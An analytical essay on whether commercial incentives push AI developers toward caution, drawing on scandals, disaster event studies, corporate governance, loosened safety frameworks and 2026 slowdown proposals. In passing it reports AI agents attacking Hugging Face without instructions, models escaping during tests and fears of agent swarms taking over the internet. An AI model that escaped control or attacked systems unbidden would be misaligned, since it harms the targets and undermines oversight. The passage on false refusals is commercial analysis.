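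xAI's finances show no sign of the scandal. On 6 January, while the images were still spreading, the company announced that it had raised $20 billion, $5 billion more than its target. SpaceX bought it in February at a valuation of about $250 billion. The research firm Apptopia estimated that Grok's share of the American chatbot market rose from about 14% in December to about 18% in January.

Each of these figures has other explanations. Investors had probably agreed to most of the funding before the scandal began. Musk controlled both SpaceX and xAI, so the February price was not an independent valuation of xAI. Outside investors later put $85 billion into SpaceX when it went public, but they were investing in its rocket and satellite businesses as well as its chatbot. Grok also had a new version and constant promotion on X, and even bad publicity may have attracted some users.

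Still, it would be hard to argue that the market punished xAI. The pictures harmed the women and children in them, most of whom were not xAI's customers. The customers who asked for the pictures got what they wanted. Only regulators had much reason to penalize the company. They could impose fines large enough to matter to it, since British law allows up to 10% of worldwide revenue and EU law up to 6%.

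### The company that failed

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. He had killed himself that February after months of conversations with one of its chatbots. Other families later sued too. The company announced new protections for younger users when Garcia sued, and in November 2025 it stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. In January 2026 it agreed to settle several of the cases.

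Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Futurism linked the failure to the lawsuits over the deaths of minors (*Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, October 2026). When the company tried to sell its assets, 42 state attorneys general objected to the sale of users' chats (TechSpot, *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*, November 2026). In early December, a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of just over $32 million, subject to court approval. The bid was about 3% of the $1 billion at which investors once valued the company. Character.AI says the service will keep running, but without the accounts and data of anyone under 18.

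On its face, this is exactly what the self-interest claim predicts. A company neglected a danger, people died, and the owners lost nearly everything.

But OpenAI has faced lawsuits over similar deaths. The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine allege that ChatGPT helped him explore methods of suicide. OpenAI denies responsibility and says he was at risk before he used the chatbot. In the year after that suit, OpenAI's quarterly revenue grew to 2.6 times its earlier level. So the kind of harm can't explain why one company failed and the other didn't.

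Character.AI was weaker in almost every other way. Its only product appealed strongly to teenagers, so protecting them meant turning away some of its keenest users. OpenAI could restrict what teenagers did with ChatGPT and still sell programming tools to banks. Character.AI also had no backer like OpenAI's investors, who were willing to cover losses of $10 billion a quarter, or like Musk and then SpaceX, who supported xAI.

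Character.AI had also lost much of what made it valuable before Garcia sued. In August 2024 Google hired its two founders and part of its research team, and reportedly paid about $2.7 billion for a licence to its technology. Character.AI then had to compete with much larger chatbot companies without the people who had designed its models. The terms of the settlements are not public, so outsiders can't tell how much the lawsuits contributed to the bankruptcy. The lawsuits must have made it harder to find new investors, but a startup in this position might well have failed anyway.

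The Google deal also weakens the deterrent for other investors. It reportedly let Character.AI's early backers cash out at a valuation of about $2.5 billion. The people who financed the company's riskiest period made a good profit, and its later owners took the loss. Investors who expect to sell before a company faces the consequences have little reason to ask for more caution.

### After air crashes and chemical explosions

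A handful of AI companies over one year is a small sample. Older industries have had many more disasters, and economists have measured how those disasters affected share prices.

*How Does the Stock Market Respond to Chemical Disasters?* (Gunther Capelle-Blancard and Marie-Aude Laguna, 2010) covers 64 explosions at chemical plants and refineries between 1990 and 2005. In the two days after an explosion, the companies lost 1.3% of their market value on average. The loss was about $164 million larger for each casualty and about $1 billion larger if toxic chemicals were released.

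Airlines have a similar record. Severin Borenstein and Martin Zimmerman found in *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation* (1988) that a fatal crash cost an American airline's shareholders about 1% of the company's value, much less than the total harm the crash did. Before the US deregulated air travel in 1978, passengers hardly reacted to crashes, and there was only weak evidence that they reacted after deregulation.

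These losses often don't last. In *The Impact of Catastrophes on Shareholder Value* (1996), Rory Knight and Deborah Pretty followed 15 companies after major disasters of several kinds. On average, the companies lost almost 8% of their value at first and regained it within about 50 trading days. Those that failed to recover were still down by around 15% a year later. With only 15 cases, the exact figures don't mean much, but they do show that a disaster can cause lasting losses at some companies while others recover.

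A loss of 1.3% would be about $16 billion for a company worth $1.25 trillion. If a safety measure cut the yearly chance of an accident that caused such a loss from 10% to 5%, it would save shareholders $800 million a year on average. They would therefore refuse to pay $1 billion a year for it, however much harm it prevented.

The figure of $164 million per casualty is more encouraging. It is far more than a court would normally award for a death, so investors may be punishing something that liability doesn't cover, such as evidence of bad management. This could be a strong incentive to prevent an accident that hurts ten people. But the loss can't keep rising in proportion to the number of casualties, because 10,000 casualties would come to $1.64 trillion, more than investors now value OpenAI at.

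Union Carbide survived the worst chemical disaster in history. In 1984 a gas leak at its plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The company paid $470 million to settle the Indian government's claims. It sold many of its businesses over the following years, partly to fight a takeover, but remained independent until Dow Chemical bought it in 2001.

Some companies do fare worse. After a ValuJet crash killed 110 people in Florida in 1996, regulators grounded the airline for months, and the next year it merged with a smaller rival and took the rival's name. ValuJet was a young, low-fare airline whose safety record was already in doubt, and like Character.AI, it had few other strengths to help it recover.

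### Why careless companies keep their customers

Customers can't easily tell which AI company is careful, but they can quickly tell which model is less capable. If one model completes 80% of a customer's tasks and another completes 90%, a customer who tries 100 tasks on each will see about ten more failures from the first. Repeating the test a week later would give much the same result.

Safety failures are too rare for most customers to learn from experience which company's model is safer. Suppose one model causes a serious incident once in a million tasks, and another once in ten million. A business that gives a model 10,000 tasks has about a 1% chance of seeing an incident with the first and about a 0.1% chance with the second. Almost every customer of either company will see nothing go wrong, and so will have no reason to pay extra for the model that is ten times safer.

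Refusals are a very visible part of safety. Customers notice immediately when a model turns down a harmless request, and they can show that a rival accepts it. Reducing these false refusals is an improvement, and safety researchers can take credit for much of the reduction. But a company that listens only to its customers will hear far more about filters that block legitimate users, such as a chemistry teacher, than about filters that fail to catch a poisoner.

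Even when everyone knows which company caused an accident, it may hurt other companies too. Frightened customers may decide that all AI is dangerous, and new laws will apply to careful and careless developers alike. Suppose an accident at one of five equal companies would cost the industry $10 billion in sales, spread evenly. A precaution that cuts the chance of the accident by ten percentage points is worth $1 billion to the industry but only $200 million to each company. If it costs $500 million, no company will pay for it alone, although all five would gain if they split the cost.

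Each company benefits when its rivals have fewer accidents, so the companies have a reason to share safety research. They have no such reason to share capability research. An industry could therefore cooperate generously on safety and still spend too little on it.

A rival can also gain from an accident. In *The Competitive Impact of Air Crashes* (1998), Jean-Claude Bosch, Woodrow Eckard and Vijay Singal looked at the share prices of other airlines after a crash. Airlines that shared many routes with the one that crashed did better than those that shared few, which suggests that some passengers switched airlines while others were put off flying.

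AI companies compete for nearly all the same customers, so switching ought to be easy, and a careful company should gain when a careless one fails. The Hugging Face break-in should have been a nearly ideal chance for Anthropic to win customers, because OpenAI admitted responsibility within days and Anthropic sold a similar product, but Anthropic gained no obvious advantage. Customers may not have cared, or they may have seen no clearly safer company to move to, since Anthropic's models had also escaped during tests. Revenue figures alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

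### When customers do pay for care

Businesses have better reasons than most consumers to want a safe model. A bank that lets an agent move money, or a hospital that lets one edit patients' records, could suffer badly if the agent ignored its instructions. Business customers can run long tests, ask for outside audits and write penalties into contracts. They also bring in about half of OpenAI's revenue, so an AI company that loses their trust could lose a lot of money.

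Some survey evidence supports this. In 2024 the investment firm Menlo Ventures surveyed 600 technology buyers at American companies. The most common reason given for moving to a new AI model was security and safety (46%), followed by price (44%) and performance (42%). In the same period, Anthropic, the company best known for caution, doubled its share of this market from 12% to 24%. But Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, and its question combined safety with ordinary data security, which may be what most buyers had in mind.

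Menlo's next survey, in mid-2025, gave less support to the idea that safety failures lose customers. Only 11% of those who build products on AI models had changed supplier in the previous year, and Menlo concluded that performance drove the changes. Because customers rarely switch for any reason, they won't often switch over safety.

Sales figures are consistent with the idea that being careful is good for business. Anthropic now earns well over 1.5 times as much as OpenAI, so a reputation for being careful evidently doesn't prevent commercial success. It is hard to say how much its reputation helped, because Anthropic's models are also very good at programming, and many businesses buy them for that.

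Cybersecurity is a more hopeful precedent. Companies once had little reason to spend heavily on protecting other people's data, but as breaches became more expensive, a large industry grew up to prevent them. Customers helped bring this about, and so did disclosure laws. California began requiring companies to tell people about stolen data in 2003, and most other states copied the law, which made breaches much harder to hide. AI may need similar rules before buyers can reward careful developers.

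Even with better information, customers would mainly protect themselves. A bank will pay for a model that never leaks its records or empties the wrong account. But it gains almost nothing when the same model refuses to help a stranger design a virus, which may be one reason banks and hospitals resisted Anthropic's rule on storing conversations. Anthropic also says that refusing the American military some uses of its model has cost it billions of dollars. OpenAI has not reported a loss close to that size from the break-in.

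## Owners, investors and the choice between caution and growth

A company can keep turning down profitable business only as long as the people who control it allow it to. At Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceX, outside investors have little say. If one of these companies delayed a model because criminals might misuse it, outside investors could complain or sell their shares, but they could not vote to release the model.

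| Company | Who normally decides on a release | Who could overrule a delay | Who could impose a delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer | A majority of the board | A majority of the board |
| OpenAI | Altman or a delegate | The board, which the OpenAI Foundation appoints | The board, or the foundation's safety committee |
| Google | Executives under Alphabet's chief executive | The chief executive or the board, which the two founders can replace | The same people |
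| Meta | Zuckerberg | Nobody | Nobody |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Musk | Nobody | Nobody |

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of US company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October, gives that purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026) explains that, in practice, investors can't successfully sue the board just because it put safety ahead of shareholder value.

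This form permits caution but does little to compel it. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue directors for striking the balance badly, so the victims of a cyberattack carried out with Claude could not sue Anthropic for neglecting its public purpose. Directors of ordinary companies can also choose caution, since courts rarely second-guess a delay that a board can defend as good for the company in the long run.

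Control over the board matters more. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of up to five trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic, elects four of the company's seven directors. The seven founders elect the other three through a single special share. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that this share carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else shareholders decide, however many ordinary shares the founders sell or give away. If the founders can't reach a majority, its votes are cast the same way as those of the public's shares. Amazon and Google hold mainly non-voting shares.

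The trust's board majority is weaker than it looks. In late October, one of its four seats was empty, so the board had three trust directors and three others, Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and the investor Yasmin Razavi. The chief executive broke ties under the rules in force before the share sale, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). Even when every seat is full, the board's nominating committee can reject the trust's choice for one of the four seats and put the question to a vote of employees. It can do the same if the trust tries to remove that director without cause. Daniela Amodei sits on the committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* The founders have three directors of their own, so they need only one more for a majority. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that founders and employees together can overrule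 the trust.

It is also unclear when the trust would get involved. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, could not tell from the prospectus who has the final say on releasing a dangerous model, and the legal scholar Kevin Frazier told him he had seen no explicit requirement to defer to the board. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) reports that the trust can stop company decisions. But its clearest power is to change the directors, which is a slow way to stop an imminent release.

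Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. Its four current members are a global health leader, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, the head of a national security think tank and a physicist who advises the government on security. Their experience should help them judge the danger from hostile states, but it less clearly prepares them to restrain Anthropic's own leaders or to object when the US government wants something harmful.

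The arrangements after the founders leave are more reassuring. Their special share disappears once the group that holds it has included fewer than three founders for 90 days. The board then splits into three classes elected in different years, which slows down a takeover. This matters for misuse because a powerful actor who can't steal a model might try to buy its developer.

### OpenAI's foundation

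OpenAI's business has also been a public benefit corporation since October 2025. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of it but can appoint and remove every director. Altman or a delegate decides whether a model is safe enough to release. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds.

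On paper, this is a stronger check than anything at Anthropic, because a specific group has explicit authority over a specific release. OpenAI also agreed with Delaware's attorney general that its directors would consider only the mission when deciding questions of safety and security, whereas a public benefit corporation would normally balance the mission against shareholders' profits.

But many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has tried to reduce this problem. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined that board in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings without a vote.

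On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board used its legal power to fire Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Employees revolted, investors applied heavy pressure, and four days later he was back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. Many employees also had money at stake, because they were about to sell shares at a valuation of roughly $86 billion and would have lost the proceeds if the company collapsed. The episode shows that even when directors have the legal power to make a decision, they can't easily enforce it if most of the staff and the main investors oppose it. It didn't test whether a board could delay a dangerous model, because an independent review found that the cause was a breakdown in trust and not a disagreement about safety.

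Employees could have even more influence at Anthropic, which has given them a formal vote on one director. Many of them joined because they worry about AI, so they might vote for caution. But they also own shares, and since November they have been able to see the value of those shares every day.

### Companies that answer to one or two people

Google's parent company, Alphabet, has no trust or foundation. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold just over half of the votes through shares that carry ten votes each. They could protect a chief executive who delayed a model, or replace one who delayed too often. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, can't overrule Alphabet. DeepMind spent years asking for a more independent legal structure, and The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had refused.

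At Meta and SpaceX, the chief executive controls most of the shareholder votes. A majority of Meta's directors could vote against Zuckerberg, but he could then replace them, and Musk has the same power at SpaceX. This means either man could put safety first for years, however much money it lost, but also that nobody inside his company could stop him from releasing a model that helps terrorists.

xAI was once a public benefit corporation too. It adopted that status in Nevada when Musk founded it in 2023 and had dropped it by May 2024, as CNBC reported the following year. A founder who controls a company can usually remove a promise of this kind as easily as he made it. Anthropic's version would be harder to undo, because the trust has to agree to some of the changes.

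Microsoft is the exception among the American companies because large investment funds could in principle replace directors who were too careful or too careless. It has no controlling founder, and each share has one vote.

### What Anthropic told investors

A prospectus is useful evidence because the company that files it can be sued for what it leaves out. Anthropic's has 93 pages on risk out of 335 (28%). *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) compares this with 38 pages out of more than 250 (about 15%) in SpaceX's. Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) describes this warning as more extreme than anything a company has told investors in modern times, and reports that SpaceX said nothing comparable when it went public in June.

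The passages on misuse are fairly specific. Nolan quotes a warning that people could use Anthropic's models for "malware creation, phishing, and infrastructure attacks", and another that misuse in biology could do even more harm. Anthropic also warned that authoritarian governments could use AI to build surveillance states. But when it discussed its own government, it presented the dispute with the Pentagon mainly as a business risk that could damage its reputation and lead customers to delay purchases.

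Anthropic told investors that its success depends largely on having the best frontier models, but it also admitted that those models may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. A company with a firm priority on safety might have added that it would slow down in that case. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic won't slow its development alone, and that it played down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He points out that it mentioned existential risk only briefly and tried to sound as much like a normal company as possible. He and Mills can both be right, because a warning that is extreme for a prospectus may still understate the danger.

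Companies that sell shares to the public must disclose the important risks. Under US securities law, buyers can sue if the prospectus omitted an important fact, and the company has very few defences. If Anthropic's prospectus warned that a terrorist could use Claude to make a weapon, and the share price collapsed after one did, investors would struggle to argue that the company had hidden the danger. An extra page of warnings costs almost nothing and could save billions of dollars in court, so a company would include it even if its leaders did not intend to act on it.

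The warnings therefore show that Anthropic recognises these dangers, but they are little evidence of what it would give up to avoid them. The comparison with SpaceX supports this. SpaceX's shorter list of risks can't mean that Musk is less aware of the dangers, because he has put the chance of an AI disaster at 10% or more. SpaceX also sells rockets and satellite internet, so its lawyers had many other things to cover.

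Anthropic's duty to the public did not put investors off. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested that it might lead some of them to pay less for the stock. But Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) reports that the price was above the expected range and valued the company at $1.5 trillion. The sale raised a record $81.3 billion on the first day, compared with $75 billion for SpaceX, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Investors may think caution is good for business, or they may doubt that Anthropic will use its freedom to sacrifice profits.

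### Computing bills and the pressure to keep growing

Founders have to pay their creditors even if they can outvote their shareholders. Anthropic has committed about $750 billion to renting and buying computing power by Mills's count, or roughly $800 billion by Mowshowitz's. Some of the contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand for Claude, while customers can cut their use quickly. If Anthropic missed certain payments, it could default on other agreements, have to repay debt early and lose access to the computers it needs.

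Anthropic can't cover these commitments from savings. It had about $131 billion on hand in October, according to Mowshowitz. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports that the company expected to keep another $117 billion from its share sales in November. Together these sums are about a third of what it has promised to spend. At the third quarter's pace of $17 billion in sales, paying the remaining $500 billion or more would take all of its revenue for over seven years. The payments are spread over many years, and Anthropic expects to be much larger by then. Relying on that growth puts the company under pressure, because the contracts make sense only if sales keep growing quickly, and customers pay most for the best models.

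A loss of sales reduces profit much more when costs are fixed. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin was about 11% in the third quarter, or a profit of roughly $1.9 billion. Suppose it delays a model and loses 10% of its sales, or $1.7 billion, to rivals. If its costs fell in proportion to its sales, its profit would fall only to about $1.7 billion. If it still had to pay for the same computers, its profit would fall to about $200 million. Real companies are somewhere between these two cases, but long contracts with minimum payments bring them closer to the second.

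This pressure is stronger against some safeguards than others. Anthropic lost only part of one market by using its biology filter, while holding back a whole model leaves expensive computers idle or running an older model that fewer people want. A company with large fixed costs will therefore tend to choose filters even when delaying the release would be safer.

Suppliers have their own reasons to prefer growth. Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment and offers financing to help pay for it. On 20 November it also bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's shares. Google is a supplier, a shareholder, a source of financing and a direct competitor. It bought about $10 billion of shares in the same sale, which reduced the further financing Anthropic could request, subject to conditions, from $20 billion to $10 billion. Both companies can influence Anthropic even without a vote, because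 each can offer worse terms the next time Anthropic needs chips or money.

### Why a company might afford to wait

The same figures support a more optimistic view. Suppose Anthropic lost half its sales for a full year while its costs stayed at the third quarter's level. It would lose about $27 billion, or roughly a tenth of its cash after the share sale. That would be a terrible year, but the company would survive it. A delay of a few months would cost far less, and while computing power is scarce, Anthropic might be able to rent out some of what it didn't need. (Its costs will rise as the larger contracts begin, so this cushion will shrink.)

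Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic generated $3.9 billion in cash in the first half of 2026. Google and Meta can pay for a delay with advertising revenue. OpenAI is in the weakest position, because it loses about $11 billion a quarter and has to keep persuading investors to cover the loss. If money were the main obstacle to caution, we would expect Google and Meta to be the most careful companies, but neither has that reputation.

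Founders might also care less about profit than other owners do. Each of Anthropic's founders holds about 240 million ordinary shares, worth about $20 billion at the offer price, and has pledged to give away 80% of their stake. That would leave each of them about $4 billion, so doubling the share price should make little difference to their lives. But it would also double the money they could give away, so a founder who wants to fund medical research on a huge scale has an unselfish reason to want growth.

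Investors with wide holdings have a better reason to want caution. A pension fund that owns a small part of nearly every listed company would lose from a catastrophe caused by any AI developer. Take the safety measure that costs $10 billion a year and halves a 1% yearly chance of a cyberattack that does $5 trillion of damage. An $800 billion company would reject it. Suppose, though, that a fund owns 1% of that company and of every other listed company, and that $3 trillion of the damage would fall on listed companies. The fund's share of the cost would be $100 million a year and its expected saving $150 million, so it would want the developer to pay for the measure.

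This is a good argument as long as at least $2 trillion of the damage would fall on companies in the fund. But these shareholders have the least power. At Anthropic, public shareholders can't determine the outcome of any vote unless the founders are deadlocked. At Meta, outside investors have repeatedly supported proposals to end Zuckerberg's extra votes, and he has voted the proposals down. A careless founder can use voting control to overrule investors who want more caution, just as a careful founder can use it to resist impatient investors.

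Fund managers with wide holdings also stand to gain a lot from a fast race, since AI has driven up the value of chipmakers, power companies and cloud providers as well as the labs. A fund loses money only from harm that lowers share prices. It would lose a great deal if an AI-assisted attack shut down the banks, but almost nothing if a government used AI to watch its critics, and the fund may well own shares in the companies that sold the software.

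## What the companies have done when caution threatened their lead

Outside investors can't force most of these companies to hurry, so how their leaders act when a rival is close behind is good evidence of how much they value caution. In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all published rules that could have stopped them from going ahead while their protections were inadequate. All three have since given themselves more freedom to respond to competitors.

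### Promises that now depend on rivals

Anthropic made the clearest promise, saying in September 2023 that its policy would require it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up. In October 2024 it added an exception in a footnote, saying it might lower its requirements if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the risk. If it did lower them, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

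In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the general promise to pause unilaterally and replaced it with the two narrow conditions for delay in its current policy. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" while competitors were "blazing ahead".

That is a serious reason. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, there is also a range of dangers where companies gain by slowing down together but lose by slowing down alone. But Anthropic knew it had competitors in 2023, when the only exception it made to its promise was for extreme emergencies. If a company drops a promise once keeping it would hurt its business, its next promise is harder to believe.

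OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, let it release only models whose risk was "medium" or lower after safeguards. OpenAI wrote in the April 2025 replacement that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. It also promised to stay more protective than the rival.

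OpenAI has announced no such adjustment. It arguably had an excuse to make one in July 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K3 with safeguards that did not block work on attacks, but OpenAI tightened its own cyber protections that summer.

Google DeepMind wrote in May 2024 that it would "put on hold further deployment or development", or add other protections, if a model neared a dangerous level before the company was ready. In February 2025 it added that its adoption of the framework may depend on whether organizations across the field "adopt similar protocols", reasoning that some protections do society little good unless every developer has them. This is true of filters against criminals, who can switch to another model, but less true of security for model weights, because a company that protects the strongest model prevents the worst theft whatever its rivals do.

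Meta and xAI started later, so there is less old wording to compare. In its first framework, in February 2025, Meta promised to stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack if it could not reduce the danger. The word "uniquely" limits the promise to the danger Meta's model adds, so the promise might not cover a model no more dangerous than one already on the market.

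xAI published a draft the same month. It covered only future models "not currently in development", and xAI promised a revised version within three months. It missed that deadline. Under the framework it finally published in August 2025, it can release a model with a high risk of cyber misuse if the model would help defenders more than attackers.

These clauses don't prove bad faith. A company that threatens to match its rivals' carelessness may give them a reason to be careful, which an unconditional promise would not. But most of the clauses loosen a company's requirements when a rival is careless without tightening them when a rival is careful. Anthropic's policy is a partial exception, because strong safety measures at all its close competitors can trigger a delay.

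### Rushed tests and delayed models

The companies have also cut corners on testing and reporting, mostly around major launches:

- OpenAI squeezed the safety tests for GPT-4o into about a week in May 2024, the Washington Post reported that July. Staff had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe to launch.
- The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week with its o3 model. One person who tested GPT-4 had been given six months, and found some dangerous capabilities only after two. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient.
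- OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that month with no safety report, on the grounds that it was not a frontier model.
- Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first safety report about three weeks later. It called the early release experimental. In August, 60 British politicians accused it of breaking the commitments it had made at the Seoul summit.
- xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published a safety report six weeks later, after researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised it.
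- DeepSeek released its R1 model and weights in January 2025. It published detailed safety tests in September, in a paper in *Nature*.
- Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025, about a week before it first had to meet it. In February 2026 it disclosed that it had used Claude Opus 4.6 to fix the software for testing that same model, partly because time was short.

None of the late reports revealed a disaster, and some of the explanations for the delays are reasonable. But when a report comes out weeks after the model, outsiders can't use it to object before the release. If the model is open-weight, like R1, nobody can undo the release afterward either.

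Known cases of restraint are fewer but involve larger products. Anthropic finished an early version of Claude in the summer of 2022 and held it back, partly for fear of setting off a race, according to a 2024 TIME profile of Amodei. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and took a lead among consumers that Anthropic has never closed. Holding Claude back was very expensive for Anthropic, although nobody could have known that at the time.

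In the summer of 2025, OpenAI twice delayed its first open-weight model in years. Altman gave safety as the reason for the second delay, pointing out that the company could not take the weights back once it released them. That delay lasted only a few weeks, but it was a direct response to the risk of misuse. Before releasing the model in August, OpenAI trained a copy to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, to see what a criminal might do with it.

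Since then, Anthropic has kept Mythos from the general public and OpenAI has restricted Astra's cyber functions. The most careful decisions have come in 2026, when tests began to show specific dangers, such as a working attack on a browser. Before that, a company could more easily persuade itself that a shorter test was good enough.

We can't tell from this record how often the companies put safety first. Outsiders notice a missing report within days, but they may never learn of a cancelled product. On the other hand, companies publicise the delays that make them look responsible. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model, so prompt reports are no longer much evidence of goodwill.

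### Employees ask for a way to slow down

In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that eventually had 1,171 signatures. They warned that AI companies could be close to automating their own research, and that capabilities might then grow too fast for anyone to understand or control. They wrote that industry and governments may need "the option to buy time", but that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown.

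The statement did not call for the slowdown itself, which probably made it easier to sign. Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and senior staff at Google DeepMind signed it. Most of the first 20 signatories listed work for Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or Meta, and none of the 20 works for xAI, Microsoft or a Chinese developer.

Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in a personal comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". This comes close to contradicting the claim that self-interest makes the companies careful. If fear of ruin were enough to make each company careful, its employees would not need to ask the government for help.

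The statement is weaker evidence that the companies share a priority on misuse. A few signatories mention cyberattacks or misuse in their comments, but the statement is about systems that nobody can control.

The same is true of Amodei's essay of 12 September. He gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without instructions. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet, potentially doing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He then proposed three steps:

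1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast AI advances.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify them.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone. The second depended on other companies and on government support, and the third on foreign governments. Amodei argued that a coordinated slowdown would let companies do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". The plan was therefore designed so that companies would give up little by being cautious. This is sensible, but it means that a company's support for the plan doesn't show what it would sacrifice.

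### What each company did next

In *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, Siddiqui (2026) reported on 11 September that Altman had already discussed with his staff a voluntary safety pause coordinated with rival labs. OpenAI was so short of computing power at the time that it had stopped accepting new customers for its $200 ChatGPT plan. A company in that position can pause training and use some of the freed computers to serve customers, so a pause is less of a sacrifice than it seems.

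Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, expressed support within hours of Amodei's essay, according to Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026). Huang disagreed, and Washington then dismissed the idea as a hoax. The table compares the leaders' responses with what their companies are publicly known to have done by early December.

| Company | Leader's response | What the company did |
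|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amodei proposed the plan | Admitted outside evaluators, delayed training, paused general releases |
| OpenAI | Altman agreed | Paused training again in September after another escape, then proposed shared standards |
| Google DeepMind | Hassabis agreed | No known delay |
| xAI | Musk agreed | No known delay |
| Microsoft | Nadella agreed | No known delay |
| Meta | Zuckerberg rejected an industry-wide slowdown | Had delayed its Muse agent |

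OpenAI's pauses were longer than any its rivals had taken by then. In August it shifted resources towards safety, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. But both pauses followed failures that OpenAI had to fix anyway.

On 30 November OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president. They proposed shared safety standards and limits on how far superintelligent AI should surpass people. They also wrote that competition helps prevent a concentration of power. This is a problem for any joint slowdown, because companies that can agree to slow down can also agree on other things, and the public would have fewer independent developers to turn to.

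Google DeepMind seems to have been moving in the other direction. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the day before those essays appeared, the company credited self-improvement for the latest leap in its Gemini models. Continuing is consistent with what Hassabis said in January, when he supported a pause only if every competitor joined.

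### What Anthropic did alone

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological threats, and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic wants evaluators to understand its systems about as well as it does, because it can't publish everything relevant to the systems' safety.

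Evaluators like these could notice misuse that product safeguards miss, including misuse by the company's own leaders. Someone outside the chain of command who can examine the training process has a chance of spotting a hidden loyalty. But the evaluators can only check and report, not stop a release, and Anthropic chose them. Anthropic says evaluators should own no shares in the company and not depend on it for money. Accenture easily meets the first condition, but it has a large business helping its clients use Claude, so METR's reports will probably be more convincing.

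Anthropic's development did not obviously slow down over the next few weeks. On 5 November, ABC News reported one group's finding that the company was developing AI twice as fast as the year before (*Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says*, 2026). Anthropic released Fable 5.2 four days later. It also disclosed that AI was now, by the company's own definition, dramatically speeding up its research.

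Then, on 30 November, Amodei announced a set of steps that did slow the company:

- Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next generation of models from November until at least January, to protect the weights better and improve the models' alignment.
- It paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and some launches slipped.
- For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research into more capable ones. Safety research can continue.
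- It had moved dozens of technical staff from building models to alignment, security and safeguards, and is now moving more than 100 others.

Anthropic's pause in releases is the best evidence here of a priority on misuse. The company stopped selling something new because criminals might get past its filters, although no law required it to. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Amodei also stressed that no incident had prompted the training delay, unlike OpenAI's pauses.

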